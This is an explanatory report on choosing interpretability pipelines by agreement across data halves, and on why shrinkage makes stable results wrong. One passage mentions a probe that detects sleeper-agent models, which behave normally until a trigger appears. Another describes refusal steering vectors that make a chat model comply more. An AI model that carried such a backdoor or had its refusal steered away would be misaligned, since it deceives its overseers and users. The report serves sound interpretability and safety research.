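# Choosing interpretability pipelines by stability across data splits, and why stable results can be wrong

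## What stability, validity and shrinkage mean in interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the computation inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Researchers start with the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Nobody can read those numbers directly, so researchers put them through a pipeline. They choose input texts and a layer, apply an extraction method with certain settings, and summarise the results. The extracted signal is what the pipeline returns, such as a direction, a set of features, a diagram of connected components or a table of scores.

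The many available interpretability pipelines often disagree about the same network, and there is usually no known correct answer to check them against. One way to choose is to run each pipeline on separate parts of the data and keep the one whose results agree best across those parts. This method favors repeatable results, but whether it also favors correct ones depends on the kind of error a pipeline makes.

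Two careful studies of the same kind of small network reached different conclusions about how it multiplies permutations. A permutation is a reordering of some items, and multiplying two permutations means applying one reordering after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a single hidden layer on tasks of this kind. They concluded that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix, multiply the matrices and convert the product back into a permutation. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup for permutations of five and six items. They concluded that the neurons sort permutations into families called cosets, such as all the orderings with item 5 in first place, and that the network combines many of these memberships to get the answer.

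Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves. Both teams had missed this structure, which links their accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also tested each explanation by trying to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy that runs faster than checking every input. For five items, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations alone gave them no useful guarantee.

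That was an easy case, because the networks were tiny and mathematicians understood the task completely. Even so, nobody had the ground truth about the algorithm inside the networks, and a third team had to resolve the disagreement. Researchers who study a large language model start out knowing much less.

### Four kinds of extracted signal

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to read out a property, and the weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The team took the average activations for a "yes" answer to whether the model is doing something dangerous and subtracted the average for a "no". The resulting direction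 separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations while it runs, to change its behavior. Arditi and colleagues found one for refusal. Adding it makes a chat model more likely to refuse requests, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature. One feature might be active on words that start with S.

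A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections to which researchers attribute a behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated text. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies information about each item to the next position. A head in a later layer uses this information to find C, which followed B earlier, and the network predicts C.

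### Stability and validity

Stability is how closely a pipeline's results agree across changes that should not affect them. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) define it as the sensitivity of results to random changes in the data or the algorithm. They treat stability as a practical stand-in for correctness, because researchers rarely observe the true interpretation. They reason that an interpretation that changes dramatically after a small perturbation is unlikely to be reliable.

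Validity is whether the extracted signal corresponds to what researchers say it measures. A stable measurement can still be invalid. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy, a person who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every time. Repeated weighing will not reveal the error, but checking the scale against a second one or an object of known weight will.

Interpretability results can also be stable but wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for a word's part of speech may instead be detecting how common the word is, since the two are correlated. If that correlation holds throughout the dataset, it will also hold in any large random part of it, so the probe will find much the same direction each time.

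The scale also shows that validity belongs to a claim, not to an instrument. Someone who only wants to know whether they have lost weight since March can trust it, because its two-kilo error is the same each time and cancels out. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent point about refusal. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, the evidence supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the intervention works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

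Instability usually, but not always, shows that something is wrong. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that several incompatible circuits can satisfy the field's usual criteria equally well. Two runs may then return different circuits that both reproduce the behaviour. The instability doesn't show that either circuit fails to reproduce it, but it is evidence against presenting one of them as the only explanation.

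This report uses "stability" and "validity" instead of "reliability", because "reliability" has nearly opposite meanings in two literatures. Gan and colleagues use it to mean closeness to the ground truth. In psychometrics, the statistics of psychological testing, it means the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between people and not from measurement noise, which is much closer to stability.

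### Bias, variance and shrinkage

Suppose that removing a certain attention head lowers a model's score on some task by 10 points, on average over all the prompts of interest. A pipeline estimates this drop from a sample of prompts, so its answer moves around: 7 with one sample, 14 with the next. *Bias* is the gap between the average of these answers, over many samples, and the true value of 10. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance of the answers from the truth, is made up of exactly these two parts:

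mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each run's error is the difference between its answer and the average answer, plus the difference between the average answer and the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The second difference is the same in every run and the first averages to zero over many runs, so the cross term also averages to zero and only the two squares remain.

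*Shrinkage* means pulling estimates toward zero or some other fixed value. The simplest kind multiplies every estimate by a factor *s* between 0 and 1. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) traces the analysis of this case to a 1978 paper by Darlington. If the original estimate is unbiased with variance σ², and the true value is β, the mean squared error after shrinkage is s²σ² + (1 − s)²β², where the first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. The following numbers are for a true effect of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25).

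| Factor *s* | Average answer | Variance | Bias² | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 25 | 31.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A little shrinkage helps. At *s* = 0.8 the pipeline is biased but still closer to the truth on average than the unbiased version. With more shrinkage, the error rises while the variance keeps falling to zero. The pipeline in the bottom row has the lowest variance in the table, but it carries no information because it reports "no effect" for every sample and every network. An analyst can't look up the best *s* because it equals 1/(1 + σ²/β²), which depends on the true effect the analyst is trying to learn.

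The fixed value need not be zero. In the 1950s, psychologists who combined several test scores to predict outcomes such as job success found that weighting all the scores equally could work about as well as estimating the best weights from data. De Rooij and colleagues explain that equal weights are biased but have no variance from sample to sample, because they don't depend on the data. Researchers disagreed about how often equal weights help. In the 1970s Wainer recommended them in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick thought they helped only in very limited ones.

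Shrinkage also occurs in standard interpretability tools. SAE training usually penalises both the gap between the original and rebuilt activations and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty, called the L1 penalty, keeps the number of active features small. Barez and colleagues note that a feature can show a low activation even when the concept is clearly present, because the L1 penalty applies to strong activations too. Later designs avoid or reduce this problem. A top-*k* SAE, for instance, keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, without penalising the size of those it keeps.

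The harm shrinkage does depends largely on what it shrinks. The L1 penalty tends to push weak activations to zero but only reduce strong ones, so it removes more noise than signal when the weak activations are mostly noise. *Indiscriminate shrinkage* weakens real signal as much as noise. If a pipeline halves every score, a real effect of 10 becomes 5 and a spurious effect of 4 becomes 2. The scores vary less between runs, but the real effect stands out no better than before.

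These definitions also work for larger objects than single numbers, with some care. A direction is a list of numbers, and the identity holds for each of them. Circuits are harder because they are sets, and sets have no obvious average. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the pipeline as two steps. It first estimates a score for each connection, which is the connection's average causal effect over the inputs of interest, and a selection rule then turns the scores into a circuit. Bias and variance describe the scores, but the selection rule can magnify small differences in scores between runs. A connection that scores just above the cutoff in one run and just below it in the next will be in only the first circuit.

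Bias and validity also differ. Bias is measured against the estimand, the quantity a pipeline is meant to estimate. A probe may give an accurate, essentially unbiased estimate of how well refusal can be decoded from a layer, but the researcher may still wrongly treat that estimate as evidence that the model uses the information. Reducing bias or variance can't correct this mistake, because the pipeline estimates a different quantity from the one the researcher is interested in.

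### What can change between runs

"The result is stable" means little until one knows what changed. Three things can.

An analyst can test whether a result is stable when the data changes by drawing a new random sample from the same pool of prompts, writing new prompts of the same kind, or paraphrasing the old ones. Split-half agreement, which compares results from two disjoint halves of a dataset, tests stability against the mildest of these changes, because both halves come from the same pool and share its quirks.

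**Random seed.** Many methods involve chance even when the data stay fixed. An SAE starts from random weights and is trained on examples in a random order, so a different seed can give a noticeably different dictionary. Seed here means the seed of the extraction method, not of the network under study. A network retrained from a new seed may compute things differently, in which case a good pipeline should return a different answer.

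**The analyst's settings** include which layer to examine, whether to average scores by mean or median, how to disable a component, and where to put the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this source of variation from sampling, using "variance" when the data change and "robustness" when the method's settings change. The distinction is useful because changing the settings can also change the estimand. For example, setting a component's output to zero and replacing it with its average value are different interventions, so a difference between their results may not be noise.

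The labels in published work do not always match these categories. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) lists "seed" among the choices it varies, but the seed selects which prompts go into the sample, as Mahale points out. Varying it therefore tests stability against data. A pipeline may also be stable against one source of variation but not another. High agreement between two halves of a dataset does not show whether a colleague using a different cutoff would have found the same thing.

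### Why the choice of pipeline matters outside research

People have begun to propose interpretability results as evidence that others must act on. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence and circuit discovery its most developed tool. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) studies a related use, in which language models write audit reports from packages of internal evidence. It cautions that readable output from an interpretability tool still needs validation, and tests whether the reports rely on internal evidence from the wrong case.

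In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite the dispute over the permutation networks as a warning. Both original papers had passed peer review and looked credible. If two such papers disagreed about a medical system, a hospital or regulator would have had no procedure for deciding between them. Lan and colleagues argue that findings go unused in safety-critical work because nobody can certify them.

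Mahale's standard for an audit is that two auditors reach the same conclusion. For two competent analysts who examine the same system with different defensible settings, this standard requires stability. That is reasonable, because a filing that depends on who prepared it is of little use. But a regulator also needs the conclusion to be true of the system, and two auditors whose pipelines share a bias can file the same wrong account.

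## How agreement between data halves is used to rank pipelines

Suppose an analyst wants to find a direction for refusal in a chat model and has 1,000 prompts. Two extraction methods seem reasonable (subtracting average activations, or training a linear probe), and so do three layers, which makes six candidate pipelines. The selection goes like this:

1. Write down the six candidates, with all their settings, before looking at any results.
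2. Set aside 200 prompts for the end.
3. Split the other 800 at random into two halves of 400 with no prompt in common.
4. Run every pipeline on each half, which gives two directions per pipeline.
5. Score how closely the two directions agree.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with, say, 50 new random splits, using the same splits for all six pipelines, and average the scores.
7. Choose the pipeline with the highest average.
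8. Evaluate the winner on the 200 prompts that played no part in the choice.

The halves must not overlap, because shared data produces agreement by itself. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) gives an example from a study of how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a language model's answers. When the same trials were used to measure both uncertainty and change, answers seemed to change much more on questions where the model was already unsure. Using separate trials for each measure reduced this strong correlation to 0.21.

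Step 6 is included because any single split can show high agreement by chance. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, a tutorial on split-half methods in neuroscience, averages over random splits for the same reason. But fifty splits all use the same 800 prompts, so their spread does not show how much the score would change with new prompts.

Step 8 uses fresh prompts because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If all six pipelines were equally stable, and their averages scattered around the same value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's score would on average be about 0.06 too high. Scoring the winner on fresh prompts removes this bias. The analyst can also use these prompts to test something other than agreement, such as whether the direction predicts refusals.

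Mei and Ma follow these last steps closely in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They study which SAE features change when someone rewords a prompt or surrounds it with extra text. They choose features using five altered versions of a prompt, freeze the choice and the expected direction of each change, and test on ten other versions. The frozen features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of candidates.

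### Measuring agreement

For directions, the usual measure is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists of numbers, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a language model's layer, usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 is much higher than would be expected by chance.

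Real activations are not random, however, and often have a large component in common. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, a study of emotion in a speech model, compared recordings using the internal representations of an emotion classifier. Two unrelated recordings already had a cosine of 0.713, so Kuli subtracted the average representation before comparing them. The *Pearson correlation* makes a similar adjustment within each list. It is the cosine after subtracting each list's own mean:

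r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · √Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Neither measure depends on the lists' overall size. Halving every number in one of them changes nothing.

For sets, such as circuits or lists of selected features, the usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Its value means little unless compared with the value expected by chance. If both sets contain a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the same large pool, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p), or 0.05 when *p* is a tenth. Zhang and colleagues used that baseline when they asked whether irrelevant text affects the same questions in different models. The tenth of questions that improved most in one model and the tenth that improved most in another had a Jaccard index of 0.09 on average, barely above chance.

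The chance level rises steeply with the size of the sets. Two circuits that each keep a random 90% of a network's connections have a Jaccard index of about 0.82, so ranking pipelines by the raw index favours those that keep nearly everything. One remedy is to rescale the index as (J − J₀)/(1 − J₀), where J₀ is the chance level, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets. The chance level also depends on the pool from which the sets are drawn. If a pipeline first narrows a dictionary to 400 candidate features and then picks 20, the pool is the 400 candidates, provided both halves produce the same shortlist.

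Tables of scores need a stricter measure when the values themselves matter. Suppose a pipeline scores three attention heads at 2, 4 and 6 on one half of the data and at 4, 8 and 12 on the other. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1, although every score has doubled. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) treats the doubling as disagreement. For two halves it is

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + MSW)

where MSB (the mean square between) measures how far apart the heads' average scores are, and MSW (the mean square within) measures how much the two scores for the same head differ. Here MSB is 18 and MSW is 9.33, so the ICC is only 0.32.

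*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) uses this one-way form of the ICC for numbers that change when researchers retrain a network. The one-way form doesn't distinguish noise in individual scores from a shift that affects every score at once. The analyst may not mind such a shift if, for example, one batch of prompts is harder and lowers all the scores by the same amount. A two-way ICC separates common shifts from other variation.

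### From half the data to all of it

Each run in the procedure uses only half of the available data, so agreement between the halves understates how repeatable the full result would be. In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published a correction. If the halves correlate at *r*, then

reliability of the full result = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.6 between halves becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Reliability has its psychometric meaning here, the share of variation that is not noise.

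The formula follows from the variances of the signal and the noise. Let *S* be the variance of the real differences between the heads (the signal) and *N* the variance of the noise in one half. The halves have the same signal but independent noise, so they correlate at r = S/(S + N). Averaging them cuts the noise variance to N/2, so the signal's share of the variance becomes S/(S + N/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r). With r = 0.6, the variance in each half is 0.6 signal and 0.4 noise. Averaging cuts the noise to 0.2, which raises the signal's share to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

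An analyst can use the same reasoning to work out how much more data to collect. If one half of the data has reliability *r*, then *k* times as much data has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Raising the reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 takes six times as much data as one half, or three times the whole dataset.

As *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* explains, the derivation assumes that repeated measurements of an item have the same expected value and that their errors are independent and equally large. The full result must also be the average of the two half results. A steering vector computed as a difference between average activations meets this last condition, but a circuit or an SAE dictionary does not, because training on all the data is not the same as averaging two dictionaries. There is no justification for applying the formula to a Jaccard index.

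Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, worked out what happens when these conditions fail in brain recordings, where researchers repeat the same images or film and split the repetitions into halves. If the signal itself differs between repetitions, the split-half estimate is too low, though the error shrinks with more repetitions. If several repetitions share noise, the estimate is too high, because the formula counts the shared noise as signal. The second error is worse for choosing a pipeline because it raises the score.

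The correction rarely changes the ranking. Because 2r/(1 + r) increases with *r*, the pipeline with the higher agreement on a given split also has the higher corrected value. The formula is mainly useful for reporting how repeatable the final result is and for comparing studies that used different amounts of data.

A reliability of 0.75 also implies a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, between the full result and its noise-free version, which is what the same pipeline would return with unlimited data. The noise-free version still includes any bias the pipeline has.

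### Correcting other results for noise

Once researchers have estimated reliabilities, they can use them to correct other comparisons. Suppose two pipelines score the same attention heads and their scores correlate at only 0.4. The pipelines may really disagree, or noise in both may be hiding their agreement. In 1904 Spearman proposed dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

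corrected r = observed r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.63 after correction. But if the first reliability is really 0.1 and is estimated at 0.02 from a small sample, the corrected value is 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

This happens with real data. Li and Ni measured how hard each image is for a classifier to learn, first by the size of the prediction error early in training and then by how much the probability of the right answer fluctuates during training. They correlated the two measures within each of 100 image classes, using about 500 images per class and two training seeds. Spearman's correction gave impossible values, above 1 in magnitude, in 70 of the 100 classes, with the largest at about 24,000.

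Li and Ni prove that the correction can have infinite mean squared error even with separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities. The squared corrected value contains the factor 1/ρ, where ρ is an estimated reliability. If the probability that ρ falls in a small interval just above zero is proportional to the interval's width, then the average of 1/ρ is at least some multiple of the area under the curve 1/t near t = 0, which is infinite. The mean squared error is then infinite too. In practice this matters mostly for small samples and low reliabilities, because near-zero estimates become extremely rare as the sample grows.

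Capping the impossible values at 1 is not much better, because it leaves many estimates at the extremes. In a simulation with 50 items, three repetitions and a true reliability of 0.2, capping gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without correction. Li and Ni suggest correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds, which keeps the correction small. In the same simulation, their rule made no correction 87% of the time and did about as well as never correcting. With 500 items, it cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048.

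The correction is particularly risky for ranking pipelines, for example by how well their scores correlate with a trusted measurement. The noisiest pipeline gets the largest boost, so a bad estimate of its reliability can put it first.

### What to split, and into what sizes

In the refusal example, the analyst split the data by prompt, which is right only if the result needs to hold for other prompts of the same kind. In general, the halves should differ in whatever the analyst wants the result to generalise across.

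Kuli's study of Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, shows why it matters how the data is split. Kuli built a direction for each of four emotions by subtracting the average activations for neutral recordings from the average for recordings of that emotion. The recordings came from ten speakers, and Kuli put five speakers in each half. With a random split, each speaker would almost certainly have appeared in both halves, and any peculiarity of those ten voices would have counted as agreement.

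Across the two groups of speakers, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself, but it also had a cosine of 0.60 with the surprise direction. The happy direction had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Only the sad direction was clearly distinct, with a cosine to itself 0.58 higher than to its nearest neighbour. Self-agreement alone would not have shown that the other three directions were hardly specific to their emotions.

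The steering results mostly matched these margins. When Kuli steered the model toward sad, an emotion classifier gave the speech an average 0.65 probability of being sad, higher than the 0.45 it gave real sad recordings. Steering toward angry or surprise produced speech that the classifier rated as more likely to be happy. Happy fits the pattern less well, because its margin was only 0.01 but steering toward it did make happy the most likely label. Kuli doesn't report how much the margins vary across splits. Ten speakers can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and a gap of 0.01 could easily reverse in another split.

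Kuli also built the directions from all ten speakers, which made different emotions look more alike. The cosines between them fell by about a third when no two directions shared a voice, and Kuli concludes that about a third of the apparent similarity came from shared voices. Some of the drop may instead come from noise, which lowers cosines, because directions from five speakers are noisier than directions from ten. Comparing emotions within one group of five speakers, and then between the groups, would separate the two effects.

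Mei and Ma's results also depend on what they hold out. They had five ways of making each kind of change to a prompt, with three versions of each. The 95% success rate came from new versions of changes they had already used for selection. When they held out one of the five ways entirely, the rate fell to between 85% and 89%, depending on how strictly they chose the features.

The size of each part also matters. Mei and Ma divided the same 15 versions between selection and evaluation in four ways, and measured the split-half reliability of both the average response of their selected features and a plain average over the whole SAE dictionary.

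| Versions for selection | Versions for evaluation | Reliability, selected features | Reliability, whole dictionary | Jaccard index of selected features across splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12 | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.539 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.681 | 0.617 | 0.654 |

The choice of features generally became more repeatable as more versions were used for selection, but the scores became less reliable after the second row, as fewer versions remained for evaluation. The plain average won clearly with three selection versions but lost narrowly with five. An analyst could therefore have made either summary win by trying several divisions and reporting only one, so the division belongs in the plan from step 1.

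In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how quickly steering vectors stabilise as sample size grows. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun took 500 pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not, and computed a reference vector from the activations of the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of the pairs. For most behaviours, cosine similarity to the reference passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

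These figures are higher than split-half agreement would be, because each subset's pairs were also used to compute the reference vector. If the errors in different pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.95 between the vector from 150 pairs and the vector from the 500 that contain them corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150.

Analysts can also use data halves to filter individual features instead of ranking whole pipelines. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) uses statistical tests to find SAE features that distinguish the responses people preferred from those they rejected in a model's training data. A split-half filter here would keep a feature only if the difference has the same sign in both halves and exceeds a minimum size in each. The sign condition is weak by itself because a feature with no real difference will match in sign half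 the time, so about 8,000 out of 16,000 such features would pass. Mei and Ma require the same sign in at least four of five observations, but a feature with random signs would still pass 37.5% of the time. They therefore also rank features by the size of their response and test the remaining ones on new versions.

### The case for the criterion

Split-half agreement is attractive mainly because it requires no ground truth. An analyst can compute it for any network and any pipeline that returns comparable results, with some extra runs.

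Comparing halves is also a good way to expose noise. Suppose a pipeline estimates the effect of an attention head as 4 on one half of the data and 14 on the other. If there is a single true effect, at least one estimate is wrong by 5 or more. A large gap between the estimates therefore guarantees some error, but a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the estimates could both be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

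The criterion ranks pipelines correctly when all the candidates estimate the same quantity with the same bias, because the one with the least variance is then the most accurate. But an analyst without ground truth usually can't check whether the biases are equal.

In Braun's results, vectors that settled faster tended to steer the model better across the 36 behaviours, but this pattern disappeared across ways of building the vector. Braun tried seven prompt formats, and two that put instructions before the question (one of them also with worked examples) produced very stable vectors. With these two, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours. But no format steered clearly better than the others, and with every format between 29% and 43% of test cases moved in the wrong direction. Vectors for the same behaviour also differed greatly between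 formats, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Choosing a prompt format is choosing a pipeline, so the comparison between formats is the one that matters for the selection procedure, and stability did not identify a better format.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that robust explanations should tend to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reaches its output. They reason that many explanations can fit a model's behaviour on one set of inputs, but one that depends on a coincidence in those inputs should fail when the inputs change. They therefore expect that explanations that survive are more likely to describe the real mechanism, and that different robust explanations should have common themes.

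An example from Lee and colleagues shows how much this depends on the kind of change. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine word for "doctor", and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which would not. They note that both readings are reproducible, and that researchers can distinguish them only by using inputs outside the training data, such as a female doctor. They call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient.

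Random halves of the training data would contain no female doctors, so both halves would support both readings equally well. The argument that robust results are more likely to be faithful therefore applies much more to tests on new kinds of input than to split-half agreement. Two halves may agree because of something real in the network, a coincidence present throughout the dataset, or a pipeline that shrinks every estimate toward the same value.

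## Why agreement between halves cannot detect shrinkage

Suppose a pipeline scores every attention head in a network for its effect on some task. Let *S* be a head's true effect, counted from the average over all heads. Each half of the data gives the true effect plus noise:

score from the first half = S + N₁

score from the second half = S + N₂

The noise averages zero, is unrelated to *S*, and is independent between the halves. In the examples below, *S* and the noise in each half both have a variance of 1 across heads. Half of the variance in the raw scores is therefore signal, and the two halves correlate at 0.5.

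### Multiplying every score by a constant

Now suppose another pipeline computes the same scores and multiplies them all by a constant *c* between 0 and 1. When the analyst subtracts one half from the other, the signal cancels and leaves c(N₁ − N₂), so

mean squared difference between halves = 2c²

The mean squared difference between the halves goes to zero as the shrinkage factor *c* does. Their correlation stays at 0.5 because it is their covariance (c²) divided by the variance of each half (2c²), and c² cancels. The mean squared error against the true effects is c² + (1 − c)², the variance plus the squared bias.

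| *c* | Squared difference between halves | Correlation between halves | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |

An analyst who looks for the smallest squared difference will always pick the smallest *c* available, and so choose the pipeline that reports zero for every head. An analyst who uses correlation can't tell the first three rows apart, although their errors differ by up to a factor of two. Cosine similarity and the intraclass correlation (ICC) have the same problem. The ICC falls when the scores double in only one half, but here both halves shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of its mean squares doesn't change.

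Shrinking every score by the same factor keeps the heads in the same order, so it doesn't change which heads are in the top ten. But it does make claims about size wrong, such as "removing this head lowers performance by 10 points".

### Shrinking toward a fixed pattern

Pipelines can also pull scores toward something other than zero. Suppose a scoring method favours heads with large outputs, whatever the task. Call this pattern *T*. It is the same in both halves and unrelated to *S*, and in this example it also has a variance of 1. The pipeline mixes it with the data in proportion *k*:

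estimate = (1 − k)(S + N) + kT

Each half now has a variance of 2(1 − k)² + k². The signal and the pattern are common to both halves and contribute (1 − k)² + k² of it. This gives

correlation between halves = ((1 − k)² + k²) / (2(1 − k)² + k²)

correlation with the true signal = (1 − k) / √(2(1 − k)² + k²)

| *k* | Correlation between halves | Correlation with the true signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
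| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Split-half agreement ranks the pipelines in reverse order of accuracy, putting the nearly useless one in the bottom row first by a wide margin. If *r* is the correlation between halves, the correlation with the true signal in this model is exactly √(1 − r), so increasing *k* raises agreement and lowers accuracy. Changing the variances of the signal and the noise multiplies the correlation with the true signal by a constant, but the order is still reversed.

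Brain-imaging researchers have met this problem when using scans to divide the brain into regions. Some methods require, for example, that every region be a single connected patch. Mejia, Nebel and colleagues (2014) warn in *Improving Reliability of Subject-Level Resting-State fMRI Parcellation with Shrinkage Estimators* that such constraints "artificially inflate reliability metrics", because they leave fewer ways for a method's results to differ from each other.

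Let *S* be a head's true effect, and let *M* be a pipeline's average output for that head over many samples of data. Each half gives *M* plus noise. The difference between the halves therefore contains only noise, and their correlation is the variance of *M* divided by the total variance of *M* plus noise. *S* appears in neither. Two pipelines with the same variance of *M* and the same noise variance get the same agreement, even if *M* equals *S* in one and is unrelated to *S* in the other.

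Psychometricians call *M* the "true score", an unfortunate name because it means the average score a person would get over many sittings of the same test, whatever the test measures. A maths test with wordy questions might mostly measure reading speed, and could do so very reliably.

When the noise is unrelated to the truth, the two ideas fit together in one formula:

correlation with the truth = √r × (correlation of M with the truth)

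For k = 0.9 this is 0.994 × 0.110 = 0.11. Split-half agreement estimates only √r, which is the upper limit on how well a half's scores can correlate with the truth. Low agreement is informative because it means this limit is low. If the halves correlate at 0.04, for example, the limit is 0.2. High agreement raises the limit but doesn't show how far below it the pipeline lies.

### Rules that select nothing or everything

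Many pipelines end by turning scores into a set, such as the connections in a circuit. Suppose a pipeline scores 1,000 connections and keeps those above 2, and the signal and noise in the scores both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. With the raw scores, each half of the data selects about 79 connections, and the halves agree on whether to keep or drop 89% of the 1,000. If the pipeline divides all its scores by two and leaves the cutoff alone, each half selects about two connections, and the halves agree on 99.6%. If it divides the scores by four, both halves almost always select nothing and so agree on every connection.

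The Jaccard index behaves differently because it ignores connections that both halves drop. Halving the scores lowers it from about 0.17 to 0.04. For two empty sets it is 0/0, so the analyst has to choose a value. Choosing 1, because the sets are identical, makes the empty circuit rank as the most stable.

At the other extreme, a cutoff below every score keeps the whole network in both halves, so the Jaccard index is 1. Rescaling the index against chance again gives 0/0, and the analyst needs a separate rule for whether to include such a pipeline in the comparison.

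Rescaling does not help when a pipeline always returns a fixed pattern. A pipeline that always returns the 100 connections with the largest weights has a Jaccard index of 1, against a chance level of about 0.05, so its rescaled score is also 1. Its selection is far from random but has nothing to do with the task.

### The penalty on a probe

Shrinkage is a routine part of training probes. A logistic probe uses w·x + b to compute the probability *p* that an activation *x* belongs to the positive class, where *w* is the probe's direction and *b* is a constant. Activations have thousands of dimensions and analysts often have only a few hundred labelled examples, so they usually keep the weights small by adding an L2 penalty, which is (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses λ = 10.

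As λ grows, the weights shrink toward zero, but their direction approaches a definite limit. At the best-fitting weights the slope of the loss is zero, which means

λw = average over examples of (y − p)x

where *y* is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. When *w* is close to zero, the probe ignores the activations. With balanced classes it gives every example a probability of about ½, so y − p is +½ for every positive example and −½ for every negative one. Each class makes up half of the examples, so

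λw ≈ ¼ (mean of positive class − mean of negative class)

The heavily penalised probe therefore points along the difference of the class means, which is also the standard choice of steering vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, derive the same expression for the first step of training from zero weights. For unbalanced classes, the limit still holds if the penalty excludes the constant *b*, because *p* then approaches the fraction of examples in the positive class.

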